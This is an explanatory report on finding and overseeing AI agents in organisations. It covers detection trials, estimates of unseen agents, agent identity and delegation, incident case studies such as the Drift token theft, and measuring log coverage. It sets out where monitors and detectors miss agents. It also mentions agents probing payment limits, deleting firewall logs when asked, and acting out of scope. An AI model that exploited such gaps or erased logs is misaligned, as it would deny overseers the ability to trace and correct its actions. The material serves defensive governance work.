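The traces fall into six layers: software identity (the program's name, location and publisher), runtime structure (the running processes and which of them started which), current network connections, installation records, configuration files, and the history that Windows keeps of past activity. Claude Code, a commercial product, left evidence in all six on the test computer. A home-made agent that behaved in much the same way left evidence only in the runtime and network layers, and that evidence disappears when the agent stops.

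Behaviour alone can't reliably identify an agent. An agent keeps a connection open to an outside service and runs commands between messages, but ordinary software installers do that too. Canale and Soulis call a program a "behavioural twin" if it does exactly what an agent does while connected to something other than an AI model. A detector that checks only which processes run and whether they have connections must flag both the agent and its twin, or neither. Agent Detector therefore also checks which service is at the other end, using a catalogue of 184 entries for AI services.

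To test this, Canale and Soulis wrote 12 artificial agents and ran them on one laptop alongside nine harmless programs. Three of the nine were behavioural twins, five did routine developer work such as downloading packages, and one repeated a simple command with an AI-related setting present. The agents kept real connections to model providers but used invalid keys, so no model replied. In each trial, they started a program, waited eight seconds and observed it for 24 seconds, during which Agent Detector scanned three times. They ran the whole set five times with an ordinary user's rights and compared four methods, counting a program as flagged if a method flagged it in most of the runs.

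| Method | Agents found, out of 12 | Harmless programs flagged, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Known product names | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour of script-running programs | 9 | 4 |
| Behaviour of any program | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

The list of product names scored zero because none of the artificial agents was a product. Both behaviour rules flagged all three twins and a routine package installation. In five further runs with administrator rights, Agent Detector found 11 of the 12 agents and again raised no false alarms.

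The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. Earlier versions of Agent Detector had flagged one of the harmless programs and missed four of the agents. The researchers corrected the detector after seeing those results and tested it again on the same cases. It found two of the 12 agents in only three of the five runs. The test also included only nine harmless programs, so a detector that wrongly flagged a quarter of all harmless software would still have about a one in 13 chance of flagging none of them.

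Timing is a more practical problem, because the trials began scanning within seconds of an agent starting, whereas Agent Detector normally scans once an hour. If a provider shares network addresses with unrelated websites, Agent Detector can identify a connection to it only while Windows still has a record of which name the address belonged to. In a separate experiment with four such providers, no connection was identifiable after five minutes. If an agent opens one connection and keeps it open for an hour, a single scan at a random moment has at best about a one in 12 chance of identifying it.

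Agents that connect intermittently are easier to find than this suggests. Canale and Soulis scanned for one such agent 40 times at random moments and found it 15 times, or 38%. If an agent like that worked all day and each hourly scan had the same independent chance of finding it, eight scans would have about a 98% chance of finding it at least once. However, the provider of the agent they scanned for publishes a dedicated range of addresses, so the five-minute limit didn't apply.

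Home-made agents leave gaps that are harder to close. The scans missed an agent whose route to its model was not in the catalogue, and another inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer running within the real one. They also missed a script that ran for five seconds, and Windows' own history would show only that some script had run. Many useful office scripts run once a night and finish in seconds. Continuously recording processes and connections could catch them, but it produces far more data to store and search.

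### Estimating what nobody has found

No single search will find every agent, but comparing two searches can help roughly estimate how many are missing. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way. They catch some, mark and release them, then catch a second batch and count the marked fish.

Suppose network logs reveal 120 agents and computer scans reveal 90, with 60 agents on both lists. The company has then seen 120 + 90 − 60 = 150 different agents. The network logs picked up 60 of the 90 agents that the scans found, which is two-thirds. If they picked up two-thirds of all agents, and that came to 120, the total must be 180:

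120 × 90 / 60 = 180

That leaves 30 agents that neither method found. Chance alone makes the total uncertain by about 20 in either direction.

The calculation assumes that being on one list makes an agent no more likely to be on the other. In practice it usually does, because well-known products are easy to find by both methods, while a home-made script that runs for a few seconds is hard to find by either. Suppose the company really has 240 agents, and that, as before, the network logs find 120 and the scans find 90. If the methods were independent, about 45 agents would be on both lists, and the formula would correctly give 240. But because both methods tend to find the same well-known products, the overlap is 60. The larger overlap lowers the estimate to 180, so the company overlooks the other 60 agents.

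Agents that neither method could ever find don't affect the lists, so the answer would be 180 whether the company had 50 of them in a provider's cloud or none. It therefore helps to pair methods that fail for different reasons. Network logs and a detector like Agent Detector are a poor pair, because both rely partly on checking connections against a catalogue of AI services. Network logs and records of access permissions should share fewer blind spots.

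Errors in the lists can also make the estimate too high. Network logs may identify an agent by an address, while scans identify it by the name of a laptop. If staff fail to match 20 of the 60 agents on both lists, the overlap falls to 40 and the estimate rises to 270. Harmless programs on either list also inflate it, so someone should check the entries before calculating the estimate. With careful matching, 180 is best read as a minimum.

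The control guarantee depends on this result. Suppose the company connects all 150 agents it has seen to a monitor that catches 80% of harmful actions, and that every agent is equally likely to attempt one. The monitor then catches about 67% of harmful actions across the company if there are 180 agents in total, and 50% if there are 240. Assuming that every agent is equally likely to attempt harm is probably generous, because nobody has reviewed or restricted the missing agents.

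### Keeping a registry accurate

An agent registry is useful for control only if each entry lists at least the agent's owner, its purpose, the logins it uses, the systems it can reach and whether a monitor reads its actions. Few organisations keep one up to date. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 21% had a real-time registry, 32% relied on records that were not real-time, 32% planned to build a registry within a year and 8% had none. The survey received 285 responses in September and October 2025. Strata, an identity company, paid for the survey and wrote the questions with Cloud Security Alliance staff. EMA's figure of 53% with an automated inventory is much higher, possibly because almost a year had passed, but also because an automated inventory need not be real-time.

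Staff then have to reconcile the registry with what the searches find. If an agent is running but not registered, they need to assign it an owner and decide what to do with it. If an agent is registered but the searches don't find it, it may have finished its job, in which case staff should close its logins, which companies often forget to do when a pilot ends. It may also be running somewhere the searches don't reach. Staff also need to check agents that appear in both places, because the registry might show read-only access to a system where the agent can now make changes.

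Finding an agent's owner is often the slow part. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 15% of respondents said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner. Lists also go out of date when nobody is responsible for them. Cequence Security reports that among EMA's respondents who restricted agents' MCP connections to an approved list, just 49% had a dedicated team that regularly maintained and audited it.

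A failed search must not look like a search that found nothing. Agent Detector sends a short report after every scan, even if it found nothing, so a laptop that sends no report for a day stands out. Each report also lists what the scan could not read. The insurer could apply the same rule to its other sources and record, for example, that last month's reconciliation did not include the mainframe.

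How often to reconcile depends on how fast new agents appear, and Canale and Soulis expect this to speed up because agents can build tools that build other tools. In their model, the number of unapproved tools grows exponentially if σφ > δ, where φ is the share of tools that can create more, σ is how many each of those creates in a month, and δ is the share of all tools that disappear in a month because the company retires them or staff abandon them. In one illustration, existing tools add 10% to the total each month. The total keeps growing if 5% disappear each month, but levels off at ten tools per employee if 15% do. That is still ten times the level reached when staff only acquire tools that others made. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured σ in a real company. The organisation can raise δ by retiring more tools, but it has to find them first.

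### Banning agents or offering approved ones

After finding an unapproved agent, many security teams will want to ban it. Samsung banned generative AI tools for its staff in 2023 after employees uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. A ban is quick and gives managers a clear rule to enforce, but the evidence that it reduces risk is weak. Canale and Soulis cite a model of how companies govern AI tools that staff bring in themselves, in which prohibition left almost as much risk as the baseline measures. This result was calculated, not observed in real companies. Canale and Soulis themselves object that if a company blocks tools it can't monitor properly, staff may move to personal devices, where it sees even less.

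Offering an approved alternative gives people a reason to keep their AI use visible, but few companies seem to offer one. Veeam (2026) surveyed 600 senior executives in North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific in March and April 2026. According to Compare the Cloud's *Veeam research*, 95% of respondents reported unauthorised AI use in their organisations and only 25% had approved alternatives in place. Approved tools don't solve the problem alone. Half of workers use unapproved tools every month even as their employers bring in more AI, according to *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026). People will keep using the tools they already have if the approved one can't do the job or takes a month to get.

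Agent Detector shows the user a notice that lists the agents it has found, marks the unapproved ones and links to the company's policy. The user has to acknowledge the notice, but the tool doesn't block any agents. This suits employees who didn't know there was a policy, and Canale and Soulis believe they account for most unapproved use. It would do little to stop someone determined to continue, and people may soon get used to clicking away a notice that returns every hour.

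A ban makes more sense where the company can enforce it technically and a mistake would be expensive. The insurer can configure the ledger to accept logins only from a short list of programs. This keeps out unapproved agents that try to log in directly, even if nobody has found them. The insurer can't do the same for every mailbox and spreadsheet, so there it depends on staff being willing to say which agents they use.

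If IT switches off the tidying agent, the clerks will still have badly formatted invoices. IT could instead add the tidying to the approved agent's job, or register the clerks' agent, give it its own login and connect it to the monitor. In both cases, the monitor should receive the garage's original invoice as well as the tidied copy so it can compare the two.

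## Tying each action to one agent

The insurer can set up a separate cloud application login for the clerks' tidying agent in an afternoon, but in the ledger even the approved agent works through a shared account. Reviewers may therefore be unable to tell which agent was responsible for a harmful payment, even when a monitor correctly flags it.

"One agent" can also mean several things. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the model, the configured agent (the model plus its instructions and tools), and the running copy. The insurer might run ten copies of its invoice agent at the end of the month, all with the same instructions. To stop a copy that is making a bad payment, staff need that copy's name. They also need the name of the configured agent, because the other nine may be about to do the same.

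### Why a company has several lists of users

Organisations rarely plan to have several identity systems. When one company buys another, it often keeps both staff lists because merging them would disrupt both businesses. Each cloud application has its own users and permissions, and someone has to connect it to the company's main login. The mainframe also has its own list, which is usually older than the others. Even if administrators maintain every list well, they may have no single place to look up everything one program can do.

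Even the insurer's modern identity system has two parts. A login service handles access to cloud applications, while a directory service holds the accounts for computers and servers on the office network. The two exchange data about staff, but neither manages accounts on the mainframe.

Most entries on such lists belong to software. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million software identities in companies, which found 144 of them for every human identity. The count covers all kinds of software, not just AI agents. If 144 is the ratio for the whole sample, those companies have only about 190,000 human users between them, and a particular company could be far from the average. At that ratio, an insurer with 3,000 staff would have 432,000 software identities, and one person working full-time would need about four years to review them at a minute each.

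### How an agent gets its access

An engineer who connects an agent to a system can create a new identity for the agent, reuse a service account, paste in an API key that other programs already use, or let the agent work under a person's login.

Creating an identity for an agent is sometimes needlessly hard. Many companies let staff log in once for all their applications through SAML, an older standard designed for a person at a web browser. Otsuka and colleagues judge it incompatible with agents. An engineer with a deadline then uses whatever works. In *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, Bradshaw (2026) imagines a team that gives a purchasing agent an existing service account with broad permissions because this keeps the integration simple. Two weeks later, auditors find orders that broke the company's rules and changes to suppliers' bank details. The insurer's connector got its mainframe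 account for much the same reason.

| How the agent gets in | Does the log identify the agent? | Can staff block this agent alone? | Can staff narrow its permissions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own identity | Yes, in systems that record it | Yes | Yes, as finely as the system allows |
| Shared service account | No, only the account | No, the other programs stop too | Only to what all the programs need between them |
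| Shared API key | No, only the key | No, every other user needs a new key | Often not at all |
| A person's login | No, its actions look like the person's | Not by closing the login, which locks the person out | Not below what the person needs |

The last column matters because the connector has access it doesn't need. It shares an account with the insurer's reconciliation job, which has to read every entry in the ledger, and with the insurer's reporting tool, which reads customers' details. An agent that pays garages therefore has a route to customers' details, although nobody decided that it should.

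*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains why API keys are a poor substitute for an identity. A key doesn't prove who is calling, so any person or program that has it can use it, and it typically gives access to everything the service offers. People also leave keys unprotected in settings files and logs. If an agent uses a person's login instead, the log no longer shows which of them acted. A clerk whose login was used to change a supplier's bank account can blame the agent, and the insurer may have no way to tell whether that is true.

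Separate identities for agents seem to be uncommon. Otsuka and colleagues cite a Gravitee survey in which 21.9% of organisations treated agents as independent identities. In EMA's survey, which worded the question differently, the share was more than twice as high. An agent with its own identity may still have broad permissions. NIST notes that companies often keep the same broad roles when they move to a modern login system.

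### One payment under three names

Suppose copy 7 of the invoice agent has to pay a garage £2,340. It proves its identity to the login service and receives a token that lasts an hour. The token lists the agent's name, the actions the agent may take and the application that will accept the token. When the agent looks up the claim in the cloud application, both the login service and the application record "invoice-agent, copy 7".

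The agent then sends the payment request to the connector along with a token. The connector runs on an office server under svc-connector, an account in the directory service. The connector logged on when the server last restarted, early on Sunday morning, and hasn't logged on since. The directory therefore has no record of this payment or of the agent.

Finally, the connector opens the ledger with the shared mainframe account, CLMPAY1, whose password is in a settings file. The mainframe records that CLMPAY1 entered a payment of £2,340 at 14:07.

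| System | Name it records | What a reviewer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Login service | invoice-agent, copy 7 | This copy asked for a token |
| Cloud application | invoice-agent, copy 7 | This copy read the claim |
| Directory service | svc-connector | The connector has been running since Sunday |
| Mainframe | CLMPAY1 | One of three programs entered the payment |

The connector doesn't pass the agent's name to the ledger. It could keep a list that pairs each agent request with the ledger's transaction number, but the programmer who wrote it had no reason to add one, so reviewers have to match the records by time. If the other two programs write one entry a minute between them and the clocks agree to within five seconds, about 15% of the agent's payments will fall within five seconds of another program's entry, and reviewers could confuse the two.

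Comparing the amounts resolves most of these cases, since only one entry is likely to be for £2,340. But this works only when the ledger entry matches what the agent requested. Reviewers most need to trace payments whose amount or supplier changed after the request, and those entries won't match any request.

Cancelling the agent's permission blocks it only if the connector checks that permission for each request. The Australian Signals Directorate warns about systems that check permissions once at startup and then keep using the result. If the insurer's connector does this, an agent that staff believe they have blocked can keep making payments until somebody restarts the connector.

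### Agents that act for people and for other agents

An agent often works for a particular person. If a claims handler asks an agent to settle a bill, the agent should be able to do only what that handler could do. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for issuing access tokens, supports this. The handler approves the request, the login service issues a token with limited permissions, and a field in the token can name both the agent and the handler.

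Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth works well when a person delegates a task to an agent. It has no standard way to handle a chain, in which the agent gives part of the task to a second agent, which calls a third. In a sound chain, each step narrows the permissions. If the handler can approve bills up to £5,000, the agent might receive permission to pay bills up to that amount on a single claim. A sub-agent that only checks the garage's address should get permission only to read supplier records.

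The quick way to give a sub-agent access is for the agent to pass it its own token. The sub-agent can then pay bills too, and the logs record both agents' actions under the first agent's name. Separate tokens fix the names, but the sub-agent's token may still work after staff cancel the first agent's, so staff have to know that it exists. The Australian Signals Directorate points out that operators can't always see the sub-agents and long delegation chains that an agent creates. It advises organisations to prohibit unapproved delegation that lacks an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom. The insurer can enforce this on systems it controls, but not on a supplier's agents.

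A chain can also go wrong when every name in the log is correct. In the "confused deputy" problem, someone gets a trusted program to do what they have no permission to do themselves. The system that carries out the action allows it because the program has permission. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that installs updates on company devices and has broad access to their files. A person outside the IT group asks it to apply a security patch and clear the firewall logs, and the agent does both.

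No one has stolen a password, and the log correctly shows that the update agent deleted the files, but an investigator also needs to know who asked it to. A monitor that reads only the agent's actions may be unable to tell whether clearing old logs is normal maintenance requested by an administrator.

The natural remedy is to allow an action only if both the agent and the requester have permission for it. To check this, the system that acts must receive the requester's name with the request, and at the insurer it doesn't even receive the agent's. The rule also doesn't fit every job. The garage that emails an invoice has no account or permissions at the insurer, so a strict version would block every payment. For requests from outsiders, the insurer has to limit the action itself. It could let the agent pay an approved claim to the bank account already on file, and give it no way to change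 that account, whoever asks.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

The best-documented case of these problems involves Drift, an AI chatbot that talks to visitors on companies' websites. The Record reports that Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams, had acquired Drift the year before the incident, and that customers typically connected it to their other systems. The main connection was to Salesforce, where companies keep sales and support records. Some customers also connected Drift to their email, the messaging service Slack or other applications. Each connection relied on a token or an API key, so one supplier had working access to the systems of hundreds of companies.

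Salesloft's *Trust Center* reports the finding by Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, that an intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, where companies store program code, between March and June 2025. The intruder then got into the cloud environment that ran Drift and took customers' tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the theft of customers' data from 8 August until at least 18 August. The thief exported large volumes of records and searched them for passwords and keys to other systems. Rapid7's *Safeguarding Salesforce* (2025) notes that such tokens can give lasting access without a password or a second login check, so strong login rules for a customer's staff were no protection.

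The incident bears on AI control even though the chatbot did nothing wrong. A monitor that read every action Drift took would have found nothing, because the thief used the tokens without going through the chatbot. The same would happen if someone copied the password from the settings of the insurer's connector. Only the system that receives a request can record everything done under an agent's name.

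In Salesforce, the thief's activity appeared under Drift's name. Larsen and colleagues told customers to look for unusual activity by the "Drift connection user", which meant separating the thief's actions from the chatbot's under a single login. Customers could do this by network address, because Drift's own traffic came from a known set of addresses. Salesloft told the companies whose software connected to Drift to treat a successful login from anywhere else as suspect. The thief had deleted some traces of the searches, but the logs were intact. Identifying the thief's actions would have been harder for a customer that had let Drift share an account with other software, because the log would also have included the other programs' addresses.

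Google knew of more than 700 organisations that the theft might have affected, according to The Hacker News (2025). The Hacker News later reported that 22 companies had confirmed by September that they were affected. Some of the 700 may have lost nothing, and the count of 22 leaves out any company that kept quiet or hadn't finished investigating.

Cutting off the thief's access to Salesforce was fairly simple once Salesloft knew about it. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's Salesforce tokens, and customers who wanted the connection back had to approve it again. Salesloft wrongly indicated at the time that customers without a Salesforce connection were unaffected. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the thief had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of accounts. Google cancelled those tokens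 too and advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as compromised.

Some companies had to find out for themselves that they were exposed. Elastic, a software company that used Drift, received no notice that the theft had affected it. It investigated anyway and found that the email connection had exposed one mailbox.

API keys were harder because Salesloft couldn't cancel them. Each customer had to find its own connections, log in to each outside application and replace the key there. A customer with no list of these connections could get one from Drift's settings. Customers also had to search the stolen records for passwords and keys that their staff had typed into support cases, because canceling Drift's tokens didn't disable those.

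The response also disrupted work unrelated to the theft. Salesforce disconnected Salesloft's main product as a precaution, although investigators had found no sign of misuse there. Sales teams lost automatic syncing of records between the two systems. Salesloft took Drift offline from 5 to 16 September, and some connections had not yet been restored when it returned. CyberScoop reported that Salesloft had not explained why the tokens were in that cloud environment.

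The insurer can prepare for a similar theft by recording who can cancel each token and key its agents use, and what else would stop working as a result. If only an administrator at the supplier can cancel a key, the insurer should find out in advance how to reach that person.

### What NIST proposes and what old systems accept

NIST's work on agent identity is the main public effort to turn these lessons into instructions, and it is at an early stage. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues described a planned project in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The project is meant to help organisations tell agents from people, link each agent to the user it acts for and connect every action to the identity behind it. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

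In September 2026, NIST finalised separate guidelines on protecting access tokens (NIST, 2026). They cover how to issue, verify and cancel tokens, according to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026). Their main audience is US government agencies and cloud providers. The agent project plans to produce a practice guide with worked examples from NIST's laboratories. It was still collecting comments in November, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NCCoE).

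Much of the technology already exists. SPIFFE, one of the standards under consideration, gives each running program its own short-lived identity after checking what the program is and where it runs. This distinguishes copy 7 of a program from copy 8 without a stored password. Otsuka and colleagues point out that SPIFFE proves that a trusted program is running, but not what the program will do next.

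NIST also recommends tokens that expire quickly, allow only a few actions and work with a single application. Another standard, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), ties a token to a secret key held by the rightful program, so a copied token is useless without the key. DPoP might have stopped the Drift thief, unless Drift had stored the keys beside the tokens. For delegated work, a newer specification, Transaction Tokens, is meant to carry the original permissions along a chain of people and agents, narrowing them along the way.

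The insurer's mainframe cannot use any of this directly. It requires an account name and password, and applies the same permissions throughout the session.

| Modern remedy | What the old mainframe accepts | Usual workaround |
|---|---|---|
| A separate identity for each running copy | A fixed account | One mainframe account per agent, which all its copies share |
| Tokens that expire within the hour | A password that staff change by hand | A password vault, which releases the password for one session and then changes it |
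| The requester's name travels with the request | One account name per session | A gateway that writes the agent's name and a request number into the payment's reference field |
| Removing an agent everywhere at once | A separate list of users | A script or checklist for closing the mainframe account |

The first workaround probably gives the insurer the most benefit for the effort. With a mainframe account used only by the invoice agent's connector, staff could tell that a payment came through that connector, though not which copy of the agent sent it. They could also remove the account's access to customers' details, or disable it without halting the reconciliation job. The paperwork takes weeks, but the insurer has to do it only once for each agent. The insurer should then remove the old account's permission to enter payments for garages, because a forgotten program could otherwise keep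 making them under the old name.

A gateway is a program that sits between agents and the old system. It checks the agent's token for each request, permits only a short list of transactions and records the agent's name beside the ledger's transaction number. The insurer could rebuild its connector to do this. The gateway becomes a confused deputy itself if it accepts requests without checking who made them. It must also be the only route into the mainframe. If the mainframe accepts logins to the gateway's account from any other machine, someone with the password can enter payments that the gateway never records.

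Password vaults are of limited use in this setting because their automatic password changes can break older programs. The nightly reconciliation job may have the shared account's password written into its code, so it would fail after the first change. Companies discover this during month-end and turn the automatic changes off. If the agent has a separate account, a vault can change its password without affecting the older programs.

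NIST's eventual guide may not settle such matters. Booth and colleagues list office work, security analysis and software development as possible uses, but not entering payments in a 1990s ledger, and the laboratory examples will use commercially available technology. The paper also leaves open how to limit an agent's permissions when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need. Limiting them is easier for the insurer, because paying invoices takes a small and familiar set of transactions.

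The insurer can test how well it traces its agents' actions without waiting for the guide. An engineer can enter 20 small test payments, some through the agent and some through the other programs, and ask the reviewers to identify the source of each from the logs. Even if they get all 20 right, the true success rate could be as low as 86%, so the test is worth repeating. If they can trace the payments only as far as CLMPAY1, the insurer knows to replace that account first.

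## Measuring what the logs record

If the insurer gives the invoice agent its own mainframe account, the ledger's log will show the right name beside each payment. But actions that the ledger doesn't log will still be missing, and log entries won't reach the monitor any sooner. So the insurer also needs to measure its log coverage.

### Two records of the same payment

An agent's transcript is its harness's record of a task. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of open-source agents whose transcripts typically contain every message, tool call and result, along with the model's intermediate reasoning. Depending on the settings, users may see only part of the transcript, so a monitor that reads only what users see could miss most of the work.

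The systems that the agent acts on keep their own logs. Suppose the agent asks the connector to pay a garage £2,340, and the connector misplaces a decimal point, enters £23,400 and replies "done". The transcript shows no error. The ledger's log shows a large payment but no invoice to check it against. A monitor needs both records to notice that the amounts differ.

Each record also includes events that are missing from the other. If an agent looks for a way around a payment limit and then gives up, its reasoning may appear in the transcript, but nothing appears in the ledger. If someone steals the agent's password and uses it from another machine, as the Drift thief did with tokens, the activity appears only in the ledger. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends using several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs.

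Tools are the main reason the two records diverge. The harness records its call to a tool and the tool's reply, but the work in between often happens on another machine under another login. One call can run a script that changes 500 files, and the transcript will show only one command. A tool can also pass work to other software, as the connector does when it leaves a file for the transfer program. If the agent schedules a report to run overnight, its transcript may end hours before the report starts. When a tool comes from an outside supplier, the supplier may have the only detailed log.

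### How records go missing

Some systems never log certain actions. The insurer's mainframe logs new payments and changes to suppliers' details but not lookups, so nobody can tell which customers' files a program has read. IDC (2026), a market research firm, argues that records of what agents did often don't exist, because agents can act and delegate without a person creating the usual paper trail. This claim is an analyst's judgement rather than a measured rate.

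Other systems keep a log that nobody collects. The insurer's file-transfer program has one on its own machine, but the engineer who set up central log collection didn't know the program existed.

Collected logs can still be useless. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published its Logging Reference Architecture in August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*, CISA warns that a fully connected source may fail in an incident because its records arrive late, lack key details, have unreliable timestamps or survive only as summaries. CISA also advises against letting a SIEM product hold the only lasting copy, since processing incoming records can remove details. For example, the insurer's central store has no field for a supplier's previous bank account. The mainframe's log includes it, but the mainframe deletes entries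 after 30 days.

An agent may also be able to change the log, like the update agent in the agencies' example that deleted firewall logs on request. METR found no agent that erased evidence in its 44 cases. The Australian Signals Directorate advises giving agents no write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete them. A company can also calculate a hash of the log, a short code that changes if anyone alters the log, and store it where the agent can't reach it.

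### The Exchange Online intrusion

In May and June 2023, intruders got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government investigation, describes the intruders as an espionage group with ties to China. The group had obtained a signing key, created by Microsoft in 2016, that let it make its own access tokens. The key should have worked only for personal email accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let it open business mailboxes too.

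Microsoft's identity system hadn't issued these tokens, so they wouldn't have appeared in a list of the tokens it had issued. The evidence was in MailItemsAccessed, a log of mailbox access that only customers with a premium licence could read. The State Department had bought that licence, and its staff had written a rule, known internally as Big Yellow Taxi, that analysed the log and raised alerts.

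State's security team noticed unusual access on 15 June, and the Big Yellow Taxi rule raised several alerts the next day. The rule had raised false alarms before, and the activity could have been normal, but the team investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day. Microsoft, which had not detected the intrusion, first assumed that the group had used stolen passwords or compromised devices. It did not discover the forged tokens until 26 June. The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from State alone.

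State needed the premium log to catch the intruders, but it also needed a rule to search the log and people willing to follow up the rule's alerts despite its history of false alarms.

Missing logs also limited the investigation. Microsoft gave 15 May as the start of the intrusion, but the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that it may have begun earlier than the logs could show, because the standard practice was to keep them for 30 days. Microsoft had no logs showing how the group got the key. In September 2023 it published a probable explanation, which it corrected six months later after finding no evidence for a central part of it.

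The Board recommended that cloud providers include a minimum standard of audit logging at no extra charge. Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers' cloud security logs* reports that Microsoft later gave government agencies access to the logs regardless of their licence and doubled the default retention from 90 to 180 days. The insurer should ask the supplier of its cloud application which actions the application logs under the insurer's current licence.

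### Microsoft's lost logs

Paying for a log doesn't guarantee that it will be complete. Late on 2 September 2024, some of Microsoft's "monitoring agents", which are ordinary programs (not AI agents) that upload log data inside its cloud, began to malfunction. In a preliminary review quoted by Help Net Security, Microsoft traced the failure to a bug that appeared when engineers released a fix for a different bug in the log collection service.

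Microsoft detected the problem on 5 September. Two weeks later its engineers began periodically restarting the programs or their servers as a workaround, which was only partly effective. Petri's *Microsoft Loses Over Two Weeks of Security Logs for Cloud Services* notes that some customers may have received logs late. Microsoft could not recover some of the data.

Accounts differ on how long the problem lasted. Business Insider, which broke the story, quoted a customer notice that dated it from 2 to 19 September. *How missing logs impact cloud security*, by the security company Mitiga, gives an end date of 3 October. The workaround may explain the difference, since logs could have remained incomplete after 19 September.

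The affected records included sign-ins to Entra (Microsoft's login service) and security alerts in Sentinel (its SIEM product). Entra's logs also feed Purview and Defender for Cloud, two other Microsoft security products. One fault reduced the data that all of these products received, although a customer might have counted them as separate layers of protection.

Microsoft said it had told all affected customers, according to Cybersecurity Dive, but the security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of two that had lost data and had not heard from Microsoft. cloudscout.one's *Partially incomplete log data due to monitoring agent issue* (2024) lists a notice in Microsoft's message centre that only certain administrators could open. A customer could therefore have received such a notice without its security team seeing it, so Microsoft and Beaumont could both have been sincere.

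The incident affected only the logs, and customers' services kept running. A monitor reading those logs would have had fewer sign-ins to check and no reason to raise an alert, so the failure could easily have looked like two weeks of low activity.

A smaller failure in January 2026 went better because some alerts didn't depend on the part that failed. A background task that supplied Microsoft 365 data to WatchGuard's service for monitoring customers' systems stopped working properly for about 56 hours. According to WatchGuard's *Managed Services Update on M365 Monitoring Interruption* (2026), the alerts built into Microsoft 365 were unaffected, so customers who received them directly still had some protection.

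### Sixty marked actions

The insurer can look for gaps like these by performing harmless actions and checking which ones reach the monitor. Suppose an engineer lists six systems that the invoice agent uses or can affect, and plans ten different actions in each. In the ledger, these might include entering a payment, changing a supplier's address, looking up a customer and attempting something the account has no permission to do. The engineer gives each action a marker, such as a made-up reference number, or notes the exact time if there is no field for one. Accounts payable agrees to the test payments, which are for a penny each and go to an account the insurer owns.

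The engineer uses the agent's own logins and tools, because a manual login might leave records that the agent's route doesn't. It also helps to decide beforehand what counts as a success, which here is a record that reaches the monitor by the next morning and shows the time, account, action and item affected.

Of the 60 actions, 41 arrive. That makes the coverage 68%, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 79%.

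| System | Reached the monitor by next morning | 95% interval | Reached it before the payment file left at six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared mailbox | 10 of 10 | 72% to 100% | 10 |
| Login service | 10 of 10 | 72% to 100% | 10 |
| Cloud application | 10 of 10 | 72% to 100% | 10 |
| Connector | 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% | 8 |
| Payment ledger | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% | 0 |
| File transfer | 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% | 0 |
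| Total | 41 of 60 | 56% to 79% | 38 |

No system in the table has coverage close to 68%. Three systems delivered all their records, and the two closest to the bank delivered three records out of 20, none in time to stop a payment.

The total also depends on how the engineer divides up the actions. Suppose the agent takes ten actions on an average invoice: two in the mailbox, one in the login service, five in the cloud application, one request to the connector and one resulting ledger entry. Weighted this way, 88% of records reach the monitor in time. The missing 12% includes every ledger entry, so the insurer could report 88% coverage without a timely record of any payment entered in the ledger.

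If harmful actions were spread across systems as the test actions were, a monitor that catches 80% of the harmful actions it reads would catch about 55% overall (0.80 × 0.68). That average doesn't show the same problem, since a ledger entry that differs from the agent's request would still go unnoticed until after six.

The intervals account only for chance and assume that the engineer picked actions at random from everything the agent does. In practice, records usually go missing for a systematic reason. If the ledger doesn't log lookups, repeating one lookup ten times would reveal little more than doing it once, so the ten actions should differ. The engineer can also take 50 real entries from the ledger's own log and check whether each reached the monitor. This can reveal kinds of action that nobody thought to test.

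The engineer then finds where logging failed for each missing record. The seven missing ledger actions were lookups and refused requests, and they don't appear in the ledger's log, so the mainframe never recorded them. The ten file transfers do appear in the transfer program's log, so the fault is in collection. The connector lost two records when it restarted. Six months later, the engineer should look for the 41 successful records again to check retention. Someone should also use the agent's logins to try to alter or delete a test record, and the attempt should fail.

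A good result can quickly go out of date. For example, a test on 1 September 2024 could not have detected the loss of logs that Microsoft's customers were about to suffer. The insurer could therefore schedule a few marked actions in each system every day, with an alarm if the record of any of them fails to arrive. Several are needed because a fault may lose only some of the records. If half go missing at random, the fault has a 50% chance of going unnoticed with one marked action, but only about a 6% chance with four.

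### A survey and the federal audits

In EMA's survey, 46% of respondents could not "easily and completely" produce a 30-day audit trail for one agent, in SecurityInfoWatch's wording. One company may have every record but need a week to gather them from nine systems, while another may have no record of what its agent did in the ledger. The answers also don't establish that the other 54% have good coverage, because nobody asked them to produce a trail. According to Mascellino, seven of the organisations said they most often first learned of an agent's out-of-scope behaviour from a customer or partner.

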